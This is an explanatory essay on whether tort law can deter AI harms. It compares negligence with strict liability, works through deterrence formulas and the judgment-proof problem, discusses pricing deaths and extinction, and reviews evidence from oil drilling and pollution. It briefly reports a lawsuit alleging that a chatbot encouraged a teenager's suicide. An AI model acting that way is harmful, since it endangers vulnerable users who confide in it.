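# AI harms that compensation cannot reach, and what must prevent them instead

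## How is paying for harm afterwards supposed to prevent it?

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets a person who has suffered harm sue whoever caused it and collect money, called damages. It covers car crashes, botched operations and polluted wells, and it applies to a new technology even before any legislature has passed a statute on it. In the United States, no other body of law yet covers AI development in general, as the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

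Courts award damages only after harm has happened, but the expectation of paying them can help prevent it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in Lawfare how the threat of a lost case or a costly settlement can push a company towards safer practices. That threat is weaker for some of the harms people fear from advanced AI. An engineered pandemic would cost more than any company could pay, and a slow decline in the reliability of public information might leave nobody with grounds to sue.

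### Negligence and strict liability

A lawsuit against OpenAI shows how the two main rules of liability differ. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that the company's chatbot encouraged him, and that OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps to make it safe.

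Under negligence, the outcome of the case depends on that argument about testing. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, explains that under this rule the injurer must pay only if it took less care than the standard a court sets. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it caused however careful it was, so the estate would need to prove the death and the chatbot's part in it, but nothing about the testing. Negligence is the usual rule. Courts keep strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, the examples Weil gives in *Your AI Breaks It?*.

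According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is also the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current US law. No state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product. If it does, a separate and partly stricter set of rules would apply. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would impose strict liability on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, propose different rules for different applications and harms.

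The choice of rule affects a company's incentives as well as how hard a case is to prove. A company that meets the negligence standard pays nothing for the accidents that still occur, so it has no financial reason to engage in the activity less. Shavell points out that it also has no financial reason to do anything a court would struggle to write into a standard of care, such as research and development. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has done much to develop the case for AI liability, thinks this problem is decisive for AI, because if nobody knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe, no court can name the precaution its developer failed to take.

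Ramakrishnan rejects this. Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless, and courts already reason that way about medicines. A 2014 Pennsylvania decision held that a company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A model with hundreds of millions of satisfied users would probably not count as that harmful. Ramakrishnan's other argument seems stronger. AI developers capture only part of the good their models do, so making them pay for all of the harm may lead them to withhold useful models. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a former novice can break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft. Weil answers that governments can subsidise the benefits directly while still making developers pay for the risks.

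### Compensation and deterrence

Damages compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying them deters the injurer. Compensation alone is a poor reason to have a liability system. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers' fees, litigants' time and other administrative costs consume a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Accident insurance compensates people far more cheaply. Shavell concludes that if nobody needed an incentive to be careful, it would be better to scrap liability and compensate victims through insurance.

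Not every lawyer sees tort law this way. Ramakrishnan places justice between the two parties at the core of tort doctrine, but even Ramakrishnan treats prevention as plausibly the larger concern for risks on the scale of a biological catastrophe. The distinction between compensation and prevention matters because a fund that pays every victim in full may do nothing to make the next accident less likely, and a penalty can deter even if none of the money goes to victims.

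### The deterrence formula

The economic model behind the idea of deterrence is short. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and H the harm if the accident happens. More care means a lower probability, with diminishing returns. Society does best when the company minimises the total of the two costs:

x + p(x) × H

The company should therefore keep spending on care until the last dollar spent reduces the expected harm by exactly one dollar. Under strict liability with full payment, the company's costs are the same as society's, so self-interest leads it to take the right amount of care. Negligence leads to the same amount if the court sets its standard there, because meeting the standard is then cheaper than falling short and paying for the harm.

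Real companies do not face the whole of H. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, allowed for two leaks: victims may never sue, and the company may be unable to pay. A third belongs beside them, since courts do not count every loss. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, considers changing which losses courts count when people die. With all three included, the company minimises roughly

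x + p(x) × s × min(rH, A)

where s is the chance that a claim succeeds, r the share of the harm that courts count, and A the most the company can pay. The term min(rH, A) means whichever of the two is smaller.

Suppose a company's AI causes $100 billion of harm, courts would count half of it (r = 0.5), a claim has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding (s = 0.1), and the company can pay at most $20 billion. The countable harm is $50 billion, which is more than the company can pay, so a successful claim would recover only $20 billion. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the company's expected payment is $2 billion, or 2% of the harm.

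Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and makes the accident one percentage point less likely. It saves society $1 billion in expected harm, ten times its cost, but it saves the company only $20 million, so the company declines. A company that pays for only 2% of the harm recovers the cost of a precaution only if it prevents expected harm of at least fifty times that cost.

The three leaks interact, so they are hard to fix one at a time. If courts counted all of the harm, the company would still expect to pay $2 billion, because it already can't pay the full award. Unlimited funds would raise that figure only to $5 billion. Certain success in court would raise it to $20 billion, still a fifth of the harm. The textbook remedy for a low chance of suit, which Shavell sets out, is to multiply the damages, so that if one injurer in ten has to pay, that one pays ten times as much. Here the award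 would grow from $50 billion to $500 billion, but the company has only $20 billion, so its expected payment would stay at $2 billion.

Weil points out in Noema that once harm exceeds what a company can pay, the company has no financial reason to care whether the total is $100 billion or $10 trillion. This is a particular problem with catastrophes, because the harm they cause can exceed what any company could pay.

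The 2% is an illustration, and it leaves out one factor that would make a company take more care and one that would make it take less. Ramakrishnan cites studies in which the damage a lawsuit does to a company's reputation deters more effectively than the money, and the formula has no term for reputation. The formula also assumes that the company knows its own p(x). In an extension of the model, Shavell shows that a company that underestimates the danger takes even less care. Leaving out underestimation seems at least as serious as leaving out reputation for a technology whose worst risks nobody has measured.

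### What a successful claim needs

The number s stands for a whole series of hurdles, and a claimant has to clear every one. To recover the full loss, a claimant needs:

- An injury the law recognises. Negligence law covers financial loss and emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, Ramakrishnan argues, existing negligence doctrine gives that customer nothing.
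- A claimant with a concrete injury of their own, a requirement known as standing.
- A defendant whom the claimant can identify.
- Proof that this defendant caused this harm. A polluting factory answers for the cancers it caused and for no others in the neighbourhood.
- A claim within the time limit. The Future of Life Institute bill would allow six years from the discovery of the injury.
- A sum of money that a court can attach to the loss.
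- Money to collect, from the company or its insurer, in a place the judgment can reach. A foreign developer with no assets in the victim's country may be out of range.
- A working court.

If any of the first five fails, s is zero for the claimant. A loss that courts cannot price lowers r, and the money within reach determines A. If there is no court, the whole expression is zero.

The Raine case looks strong on most of this list because it involves a death, a family, a named company and records of the conversations. In a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the claim, and the companies later agreed to settle. Tort law can therefore apply to AI when the harm resembles those that courts have always dealt with.

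### Liability or regulation

The alternative to paying afterwards is a rule that applies beforehand, such as a duty to test a model before release. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four factors for choosing between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

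Companies usually know more about their own risks than regulators do, which is a reason to prefer liability. A regulator who cannot tell one company's risks from another's must set a single standard, which will be too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Liability lets each company decide what precautions to take, and frontier AI developers know far more about their models than any agency does. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, bases much of the case for liability on this difference in knowledge. Weil argues that regulators are good at enforcing established safety practices but bad at getting companies to invent new ones.

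The next two factors favor regulation. A testing requirement binds a company that could never pay for a disaster just as it binds a rich one, and it does not depend on a victim finding a lawyer. Cost generally favors liability, because nobody spends anything on it until harm occurs, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. But with only a handful of frontier developers to inspect, that advantage is probably small.

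In Shavell's model, liability alone is best when companies can pay in full and victims always sue. When the incentive from liability is somewhat weaker, the best policy combines liability with regulation and sets a lower standard than regulators would choose on their own, because liability leads riskier companies to exceed it. When the incentive is much weaker, no company does more than the standard requires, so liability adds nothing. A company that bears only 2% of the harm it causes looks close to the last case.

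That would settle the matter for catastrophic AI risk if regulators knew what Shavell's model assumes they know: how much each increment of care reduces the chance of an accident, and how harm is distributed across companies. Nobody knows either for frontier AI. Weil argues that no agency could at present write rules, short of a ban, that would make arbitrarily capable systems safe, and proposes repairing the incentive instead. Ramakrishnan starts from the same ignorance but wants regulators or independent experts to have legal power to check that developers are investigating their risks. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree more about which of liability's failures can be repaired than about where liability fails.

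Compensation fails as a deterrent for what Weil calls practically non-compensable harm, which is harm so large that nobody could enforce a judgment for it, because the award would bankrupt the company or because the disaster had stopped the courts from functioning. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) adds the extreme case of human extinction, after which nobody would be left to sue. An uninsurable risk, also Weil's term, is the risk of harm on this scale, beyond what the company and its insurers together could pay.

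Harm is legally non-compensable when nobody could win a legal claim for it, however rich the defendant. Weil's examples are political disinformation, election interference, and harm caused through a chain of events too long for a court to follow. In one such chain, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, OpenAI speeds up its work in response to the competition, and OpenAI's next system hurts someone. Meta contributed to that injury, but no court would make it pay.

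More money would help with the first class of harms, where the lack of it is the obstacle, at least until the courts themselves stop working, but it would not help at all with the second. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) adds a complication for concentrated power: many governments are immune from suit by default, and officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss.

The table applies the listed conditions to typical cases of four kinds of harm, and individual cases can differ. For example, a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may have a good claim for defamation, even though no one has a claim for the general loss of trust in what people read. "Slow, diffuse harm" means harm spread over so many people, or so many years, that each person loses little or cannot prove a loss.

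| Harm | Conditions it typically fails | Effect in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Money to collect; a working court; at the extreme, a living claimant | A is far below H, and s falls to zero if the courts stop working |
| Slow, diffuse harm | An identifiable defendant; proof of causation; a claim within the time limit | s is small |
| Damage to public knowledge | A recognised injury; a claimant with a loss of their own; a sum a court can set | s is close to zero, and r is small |
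| Concentration of power | A recognised injury; a claimant with a loss of their own; a court able to enforce its judgment, if the state holds the power | s is close to zero |

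## Which losses can money not make good, and does that stop damages from deterring?

Money cannot make good a loss like death, but the prospect of paying damages can still help prevent it. Deterrence depends only on what a company expects to lose, and a court can make whoever caused a death pay even though the victim cannot collect.

Some awards make sense only on this reasoning. In *Theories of compensation* (2010), the political philosopher Robert Goodin discusses damages for lost enjoyment of life awarded to people with brain damage so severe that they will never know what they have lost. The money can't give them any enjoyment back. The awards rest on the principle that "it should not be cheaper to kill than to maim".

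### Two kinds of compensation

Goodin calls compensation means-replacing when it gives people another way to pursue the ends they already had. Examples are an artificial leg and enough money to replace a wrecked car with a new one. Ends-displacing compensation offers satisfactions of a different sort, such as a Mediterranean cruise for someone in mourning. The cruise might in principle leave the mourner as well off as before, even by their own judgment, but it pushes them into a different life that they did not choose.

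Goodin compares this to selling a house without asking its owner, even at an excellent price that the owner might have accepted. The argument does not require irreplaceable things to have infinite value, since painters sell unique canvases all the time. When a commission planning a third London airport asked residents what sum would make up for having to move, 8% said that no sum would. Goodin thinks few of them would deny that £5 million would leave them better off in some sense, but their point was that it would not replace the friends they would lose.

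Goodin concludes that a promise to pay cannot justify deliberately imposing an irreplaceable loss, although the victims should still get the money afterwards. By this reasoning, a government may pay £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by snipers, but it should not use that figure to decide whether flak jackets are worth buying. *The Irreplaceability of Place*, an article on small island states, goes further, arguing that both kinds of compensation fail people who lose their homeland and that the ends-displacing kind can add to the harm.

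A company makes the flak-jacket calculation when it chooses safety measures by comparing their cost with the damages it expects to pay. That is a good reason not to treat damages as a licence to cause harm, but it doesn't show that damages fail to deter. Goodin describes tort law as partly an indirect way of preventing injuries.

### Why not allow any risk that someone will pay for?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asks why a society should ever prohibit an act if it could allow the act and require full compensation for the victims. One answer is that this would be unfair, because full compensation only leaves victims as well off as they would have been without the act, and whoever harmed them keeps the entire gain. The victims could have negotiated for a share of that gain beforehand.

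Nozick's other main answer is fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour collected $2,000 for a broken arm may think the neighbour lucky, but would spend an anxious month if a stranger said he might break their arm and would pay them $2,000 if he did. People whose arms are never broken get nothing for their anxiety, so the public has a legitimate interest in banning the act. Nozick admits that if people could get used to such threats, fear would not be a very deep reason for the ban. Still, the argument applies to catastrophic AI risk, because people who fear a disaster that never happens will not be able to claim compensation for their fear.

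*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) sets out three ways for the law to protect something a person is entitled to. Under a property rule, others may take it only at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it if they pay a price set by a court or other public body. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell it, which is how the law treats a person's freedom from slavery.

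Accidents fall under a liability rule because a driver cannot negotiate with every pedestrian before setting out, and requiring consent would rule out driving. One can accept this rule without believing that money makes up for a lost arm. A thief, however, could have made the owner an offer, so Calabresi and Melamed want thieves to pay more than the value of what they took. Otherwise anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule by taking what they wanted and paying its value.

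Like a driver, an AI developer cannot seek the consent of everyone its model might hurt. But a liability rule also needs a public body that can set a tolerable price for the harm. Calabresi and Melamed argue that where no acceptable measure of a harm exists, the state must either ignore the harm or forbid its cause. They also see a possible case for limiting pollution by an inalienability rule when later generations could not reverse the damage.

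### What courts count when someone dies

Damages for death can deter too little even when the company is rich and every family sues. Arlen (1998), in *Tort Damages*, a survey of the economic research, reports that US law covers the financial losses from a death and the victim's pain and suffering, with punitive damages in some cases. Rules differ between states, and many states let close relatives claim for lost companionship. But damages generally leave out the value of the life to the person who died. The quick death of a retired person with no dependants can therefore cost a defendant less than a crippling injury. In one study that Arlen cites, awards for pain and suffering before death averaged $83,700 in 1987 dollars, with a median of $28,500.

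One problem is that compensation and deterrence require different sums. Goodin uses an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a woman would pay $5,000 for treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%. That implies she values a healthy breast at $100,000. She might still sensibly insure only her medical bills, because an insurance payment would not restore the breast. For much the same reason, a vicar had insured a £100,000 Constable painting for only £2,000 before thieves stole it from his church. Damages set at the amount people would insure for are too low to reflect what they would pay to avoid the loss.

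The value of a statistical life is US officials' figure for what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012, after adjustments for prices and incomes. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death, without knowing whose it would be.

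Suppose courts award $1.42 million for each death, a tenth of the official value of $14.2 million. A company can spend $4 million on a safeguard that cuts the expected number of deaths from three to one. At the official value, the safeguard prevents $28.4 million of harm. But under strict liability, the company expects to pay $4.26 million without the safeguard and $5.42 million with it, including its cost, so the company doesn't buy it.

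Negligence could restore the incentive to install the safeguard. If a court would treat the safeguard as part of reasonable care, a company that skips it pays for all three deaths, or $4.26 million, while a company that installs it pays only its $4 million cost. Arlen reports this advantage of negligence, but also a qualification that removes it here. If the company has to pay only for the two deaths that its carelessness caused, it owes $2.84 million and skips the safeguard again. Arlen also cites an argument by Kaplow and Shavell that courts need to know how large a loss is to decide how much care was due, so a court that undervalues lives may also set the standard of care too low.

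An award of $14.2 million per death would make the safeguard worth buying under either rule. It might also give families far more than the victims would have insured themselves for. Arlen describes a way to split awards that exceed the victim's loss, in which the defendant pays the full amount, the victim's side receives compensation, and the state takes the rest. The same split could work for deaths.

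### Pricing a million deaths, and everyone

At $14.2 million each, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion, about an eighth of annual world output if that is roughly $115 trillion. The deaths of all 8.2 billion or so people now alive come to about $116 quadrillion, or a thousand years of world output.

The second total doesn't measure what anyone would pay. The $14.2 million comes from choices about small risks, and few people could pay that much even to escape certain death. It is also an American figure, and most people in the world earn far less. The multiplication is more reasonable for small changes in probability. On these numbers, cutting the chance of everyone dying by one in a million would be worth about $116 billion, or $4.8 billion if we counted only the 340 million or so people in the United States.

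Changing what courts count toward damages, as Weil has considered, would matter most for accidents that a company could still pay for. At the official value of $14.2 million per death, damages for a thousand deaths would be $14.2 billion, and at a tenth of that value they would be $1.42 billion. A company that could pay either sum would have much more reason to be careful if it faced the larger one. For a million deaths, even the lower value gives $1.42 trillion, and the company's ability to pay is again the obstacle.

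### Is it a mistake to price such losses at all?

One objection to these sums is that the end of humanity cannot have a price, because a price is what someone would accept in exchange for a thing, and nobody could accept anything in exchange for that. Goodin argues against one version of this objection, the claim that some values cannot be compared at all. Sartre wrote of a student torn between joining the Resistance and staying with his mother. Goodin replies that if the two options were beyond comparison, the student might as well flip a coin, which makes a hard choice look easy.

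The other reply is that every safety rule implies a price. A regulator that rejects a $50 million safeguard as too expensive, when it would save ten lives, has valued each life at less than $5 million.

In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting air pollution, because it thought the old estimates conveyed more certainty than the evidence supported. Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) quotes a New York Times headline that put the agency's new value for a human life at zero dollars. An EPA spokesperson told The Republic that declining to put a dollar value on health effects was not the same as ignoring them.

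The headline goes too far. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, points out in GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that some of the agency's other rules assess health benefits without pricing them. But he also thinks a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis has to try to price both costs and benefits. Without a stated figure, it is hard to check whether an agency values lives consistently across rules.

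The argument from implied prices is weaker for extreme AI risks, because the probabilities are unknown too. Nobody can calculate the price a testing rule implies for human survival without knowing how much the rule reduces the risk. The argument also does not refute Goodin's main point, because using a price to decide how much to spend on prevention is different from treating payment as permission to cause harm.

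### Claimants who cannot exist

After an ordinary death, the law lets someone else claim damages, usually the estate or the family. Nozick suggests that people could also benefit while alive by selling the right to any payment due on their death to a firm that buys many such rights. Neither arrangement works for extinction, because it leaves no family or estate, and no firm would buy a right that pays out only when nobody is left to collect. The company's managers would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful apart from liability. But if they think only of themselves and their families, they take into account only a handful of the eight billion deaths.

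People who are never born raise a different problem for compensation, which Goodin defines as bringing a person up to some baseline, typically the position they held before the loss. Nozick's test is whether the person ends up no worse off than they would otherwise have been. Someone who never exists has no earlier position and no level of well-being to compare. Nozick's test may also fail for people born after a catastrophe that humanity survives. A large enough disaster changes who meets whom and when they have children, so many of those born later would not have existed without it. It is then hard to say that the disaster made them worse off, which philosophers call the non-identity problem.

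A legislature could authorise a public official to sue on behalf of future generations, and the company responsible would owe the same amount whoever received it. Courts would have to decide how many future people to count and over how many centuries, and almost any total would be arbitrary. After extinction, no official would be left to sue, so the prospect of damages for extinction itself gives a company no reason to take care.

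## What happens when the harm is larger than the company can pay?

A company that could not pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and the standard account is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 in assets loses all of it whether they are held liable for $30,000 of harm or $100,000. Shavell applies the term to anyone who could not pay in full, though lawyers sometimes reserve it for defendants who own nothing. His usage can include large companies, for instance after an oil spill or the sale of a drug with bad side effects.

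The shortfall weakens a company's reasons to avoid dangerous activities and to spend on safety. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the utility could never lose more than $100 million. It might also spend too little on safety once the plant is running. It has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, either. If someone with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of liability cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims.

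How much care a company takes depends on its wealth and on the liability rule. Shavell shows that under strict liability, a company with very few assets takes no care, and care rises gradually as assets grow. Under negligence, a poor company behaves the same way, because ignoring the court's standard costs it less than meeting it. But at some level of wealth, still too low to cover the full harm, the company switches to meeting the standard in full, because doing so removes its liability, whereas care under strict liability only makes a payout less likely.

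### A $200 billion harm and $5 billion in assets

In Ramakrishnan's example, an AI developer has $5 billion in assets, and its model has a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can adopt a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime. The table shows what each would cost the company and society under strict liability. The company's total is its safety spending plus the chance of catastrophe times its $5 billion in assets. Society's total is calculated the same way, but with the full $200 billion.

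| Safety regime | Cost of the regime | Chance of catastrophe | Company's total | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The company chooses the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for society. The comprehensive regime costs $190 million more than the basic one and prevents an additional $1.8 billion of expected harm, but it reduces the company's expected payment by only $45 million.

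The company would prefer the advanced regime if it had more than $8 billion in assets, and the comprehensive regime if it had more than $37.5 billion. It would therefore make the right choice with assets worth less than a fifth of the $200 billion harm. A company needs less at stake to pay for a precaution that offers better value.

### Does negligence do better?

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives better incentives than strict liability when a company could not pay for the harm it caused. In one example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of a catastrophe, which would cause $5 trillion of damage with the more profitable release and $1 trillion with the safer one. Under strict liability, a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer either way, so it might as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, a jury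 might decide that the developer took reasonable care by choosing the safer release, and then the developer would owe nothing. Even a modestly better chance of avoiding bankruptcy in court would be worth giving up some profit.

The three-regime example supports part of this argument. If courts accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, a company that adopts it pays $50 million and has no liability. The basic regime would cost it $60 million in total, so the company upgrades, and the total cost to society falls from $2.01 billion to $1.05 billion.

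If courts require the comprehensive regime, however, meeting the standard costs $200 million. The company would do better to stay with the basic regime and risk bankruptcy, at an expected cost of $60 million. The stricter standard therefore leaves society worse off than the more lenient one. No rule that threatens only the company's assets could make the comprehensive regime worth buying here, because a company with no precautions expects to pay $100 million and won't spend $200 million to avoid that. The comprehensive standard would start to work once the company had more than $30 billion in assets, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability, so negligence has a modest advantage.

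Ramakrishnan acknowledges that even the incentive to upgrade to the advanced regime is only as strong as the company's confidence that courts will reward real reductions in risk. If the basic regime would certainly count as negligent, the company upgrades only when it sees a better than 60% chance that a court will accept the advanced regime. The upgrade also depends on the company expecting to pay for every accident under the basic regime, including the half that the advanced regime would not have prevented. If it owed damages only for the preventable half, the basic regime would cost $35 million in total and would again be the cheaper choice.

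Researchers also disagree about which liability rule produces more care. Shavell's model treats care as effort rather than spending, so it doesn't have to track how safety spending reduces the money left for victims, an effect Shavell considered unimportant. But *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability produces more of it than negligence does. The effect is tiny in Ramakrishnan's example, where subtracting the safety spending from the company's assets changes none of the totals by more than $250,000, but it could matter for a small developer that spent much of its wealth on safety.

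Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives more influence to the people in a company who worry about risk. Under negligence, the company's chief lawyer can tell managers that better testing offers some protection against bankruptcy. The lawyer can't make that argument under strict liability, and more of the decisions may fall to businesspeople and programmers, who might be less sensitive to the danger. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how companies make decisions, and a company's engineers could be more cautious than its lawyer.

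### Should the company build the model at all?

Weil favors strict liability partly because a company that meets the negligence standard has no financial reason to do less of a risky activity. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put more pedestrians in danger, but hardly any judge would let a jury call the choice negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would take the longer route only when the view was worth the added risk. Weil thinks strict liability would make AI developers decide whether to build or release a frontier model in the same way.

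Ramakrishnan's reply, that the release itself can be negligent, has support beyond the Pennsylvania drug case. In a 1951 British case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Juries are instructed to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the instructions don't separate how carefully someone acted from whether they should have acted. Under social norms, a scenic drive is excusable, but releasing a system that might do serious harm in unpredictable ways is not. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and thinks a developer that did so would be inviting punitive damages.

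I expect a jury would follow this reasoning for a plainly reckless release, but it is harder to apply to how much a developer does. A court would struggle to say that a developer should have trained two models instead of three, or served half as many customers. Shavell suggests this is one reason courts in negligence cases mostly judge care rather than the amount of activity. Strict liability doesn't require a court to answer such questions, because the company pays for whatever harm results.

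That advantage shrinks when the company can't pay. In the earlier example of the three regimes, a developer that could pay the full $200 billion would build the model under strict liability only if it expected to earn more than $400 million before safety and liability costs. Under negligence, with the comprehensive regime as the standard, it would build if it expected to earn more than $200 million. The $200 million difference is the expected harm that remains after good precautions.

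With only $5 billion in assets, the developer would, under strict liability, build any model expected to earn more than $60 million. Under negligence, with the advanced regime as the standard, it would build any model expected to earn more than $50 million. Compared with negligence, strict liability therefore discourages only models that would earn between $50 million and $60 million, even though safety spending and expected harm total more than $1 billion under either rule. Weil is right that strict liability can influence the decision to build, but only to the extent that the company has money to lose.

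### Evidence from oil drilling and pollution

Several studies of American industry have tested the model's assumption that companies respond to what they stand to lose. The most detailed, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), examines a 2001 Texas law that required oil and gas drillers to buy private cover for damage they might otherwise avoid paying for by going bankrupt. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Risky business* (2019), insurers based premiums on a driller's ability to pay for environmental costs and its safety record.

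The requirement took effect when each driller renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so drillers could not delay it, and Boomhower could compare the output of covered and not-yet-covered firms in the same month. Output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of firms. In the smallest fifth, 28% of firms left the industry that year, up from 16.5% the year before. In the largest fifth, about 7% left in each year.

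Environmental damage fell as well. The number of orphan wells, which no remaining owner will clean up, that departing firms left each month fell from about 16 before the requirement to about three afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by about 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

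The evidence is stronger for orphan wells than for blowouts, which are rare and which Boomhower could count only statewide. Part of the improvement came from the worst firms leaving rather than from firms becoming more careful. Most of the departing firms' production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. This still fits Shavell's account, in which companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause are too willing to take on dangerous work. But these were very small businesses. Four-fifths of Texas drillers had annual revenue below about $1.05 million, so the study shows that the problem is real without showing how a trillion-dollar company would behave.

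A 2008 court decision made it harder for companies to shed some cleanup duties in bankruptcy. Lenders to companies near bankruptcy then stood to lose more from pollution, which gave them a reason to press for lower emissions. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that after the decision, the affected companies paid more to borrow and polluted less.

Companies can also deliberately make themselves judgment-proof by moving dangerous work into a smaller firm with little to lose. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for evidence of this in the creation of small firms in the United States between 1967 and 1980. They focused on hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, because the delay gives a company time to arrange its affairs before anyone sues. In a related book chapter, they link changes in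 liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky industries. They conclude that this kind of divestiture may be a significant problem. The evidence is indirect, since a new small firm in a hazardous industry may have been founded for some other reason.

The production of the pesticide Kepone shows how the arrangement can work. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) recounts that in 1973 Allied Chemical handed production to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two of Allied's former employees. Kepone dust covered the plant floor, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company never paid because by then it was worth $32.

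Alberini and Austin studied toxic spills in American states from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for cleaning up polluted sites rose from 27 to 40. They found that strict liability reduced the severity of spills, but only after allowing for the fact that states with serious spills were more likely to adopt it. They also found signs that companies were shifting riskier production to smaller firms, and thought the practice was widespread. This qualifies the case for strict liability, because a rule that makes large companies more careful may also give them a reason to move dangerous work to other firms.

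Large companies can sometimes limit their liability by using a subsidiary instead of an outside contractor. Under limited liability, a company's owners normally lose no more than they invested in it, even when the owner is another company. American appeals courts once disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution. In 1998 the Supreme Court's Bestfoods decision overruled the courts that had given parents less protection. Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries in the regions where the law changed with subsidiaries elsewhere.

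Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that stronger liability protection for parent companies increased their subsidiaries' toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. The increase came mainly from the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts. Subsidiaries did not appear to produce more, but they invested less in equipment to control pollution, the cut in care that Shavell's model predicts. An AI company could use the same structure by releasing its riskiest products through a subsidiary with few assets, although a very small firm could hardly afford to train a frontier model alone.

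The effect runs in the same direction in the drilling and pollution studies. But those studies measure events that happen often enough to be counted, and nobody has comparable data on how companies respond to the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### What could a frontier developer pay?

The largest developers now have far more than $5 billion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

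Suppose such a company had $81 billion to lose. In Ramakrishnan's example, it would choose the comprehensive regime under either liability rule, so for the richest developers the problem starts with harms larger than $200 billion. At the official US value of a life, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion. The $81 billion would cover less than 1% of that. The full $1.75 trillion would cover about 12%, but victims could not collect anything close to that amount.

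A company's market value is its number of shares multiplied by the share price. The company doesn't hold that money. It has its cash, equipment, software and business, minus its debts. Anthropic received at most about $81 billion from the base offering before fees, and less if existing shareholders were among the sellers. AI developers can also use up cash quickly. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

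A company facing huge damages could try to raise money by selling new shares, but investors would know that most of their money would go to the victims. The catastrophe might also have ended the profits that supported the old share price, since customers could leave and governments could ban the model. A bankruptcy court could give victims ownership of the company, but only of what was left after the disaster. Limited liability would normally protect shareholders' personal wealth from the victims' claims.

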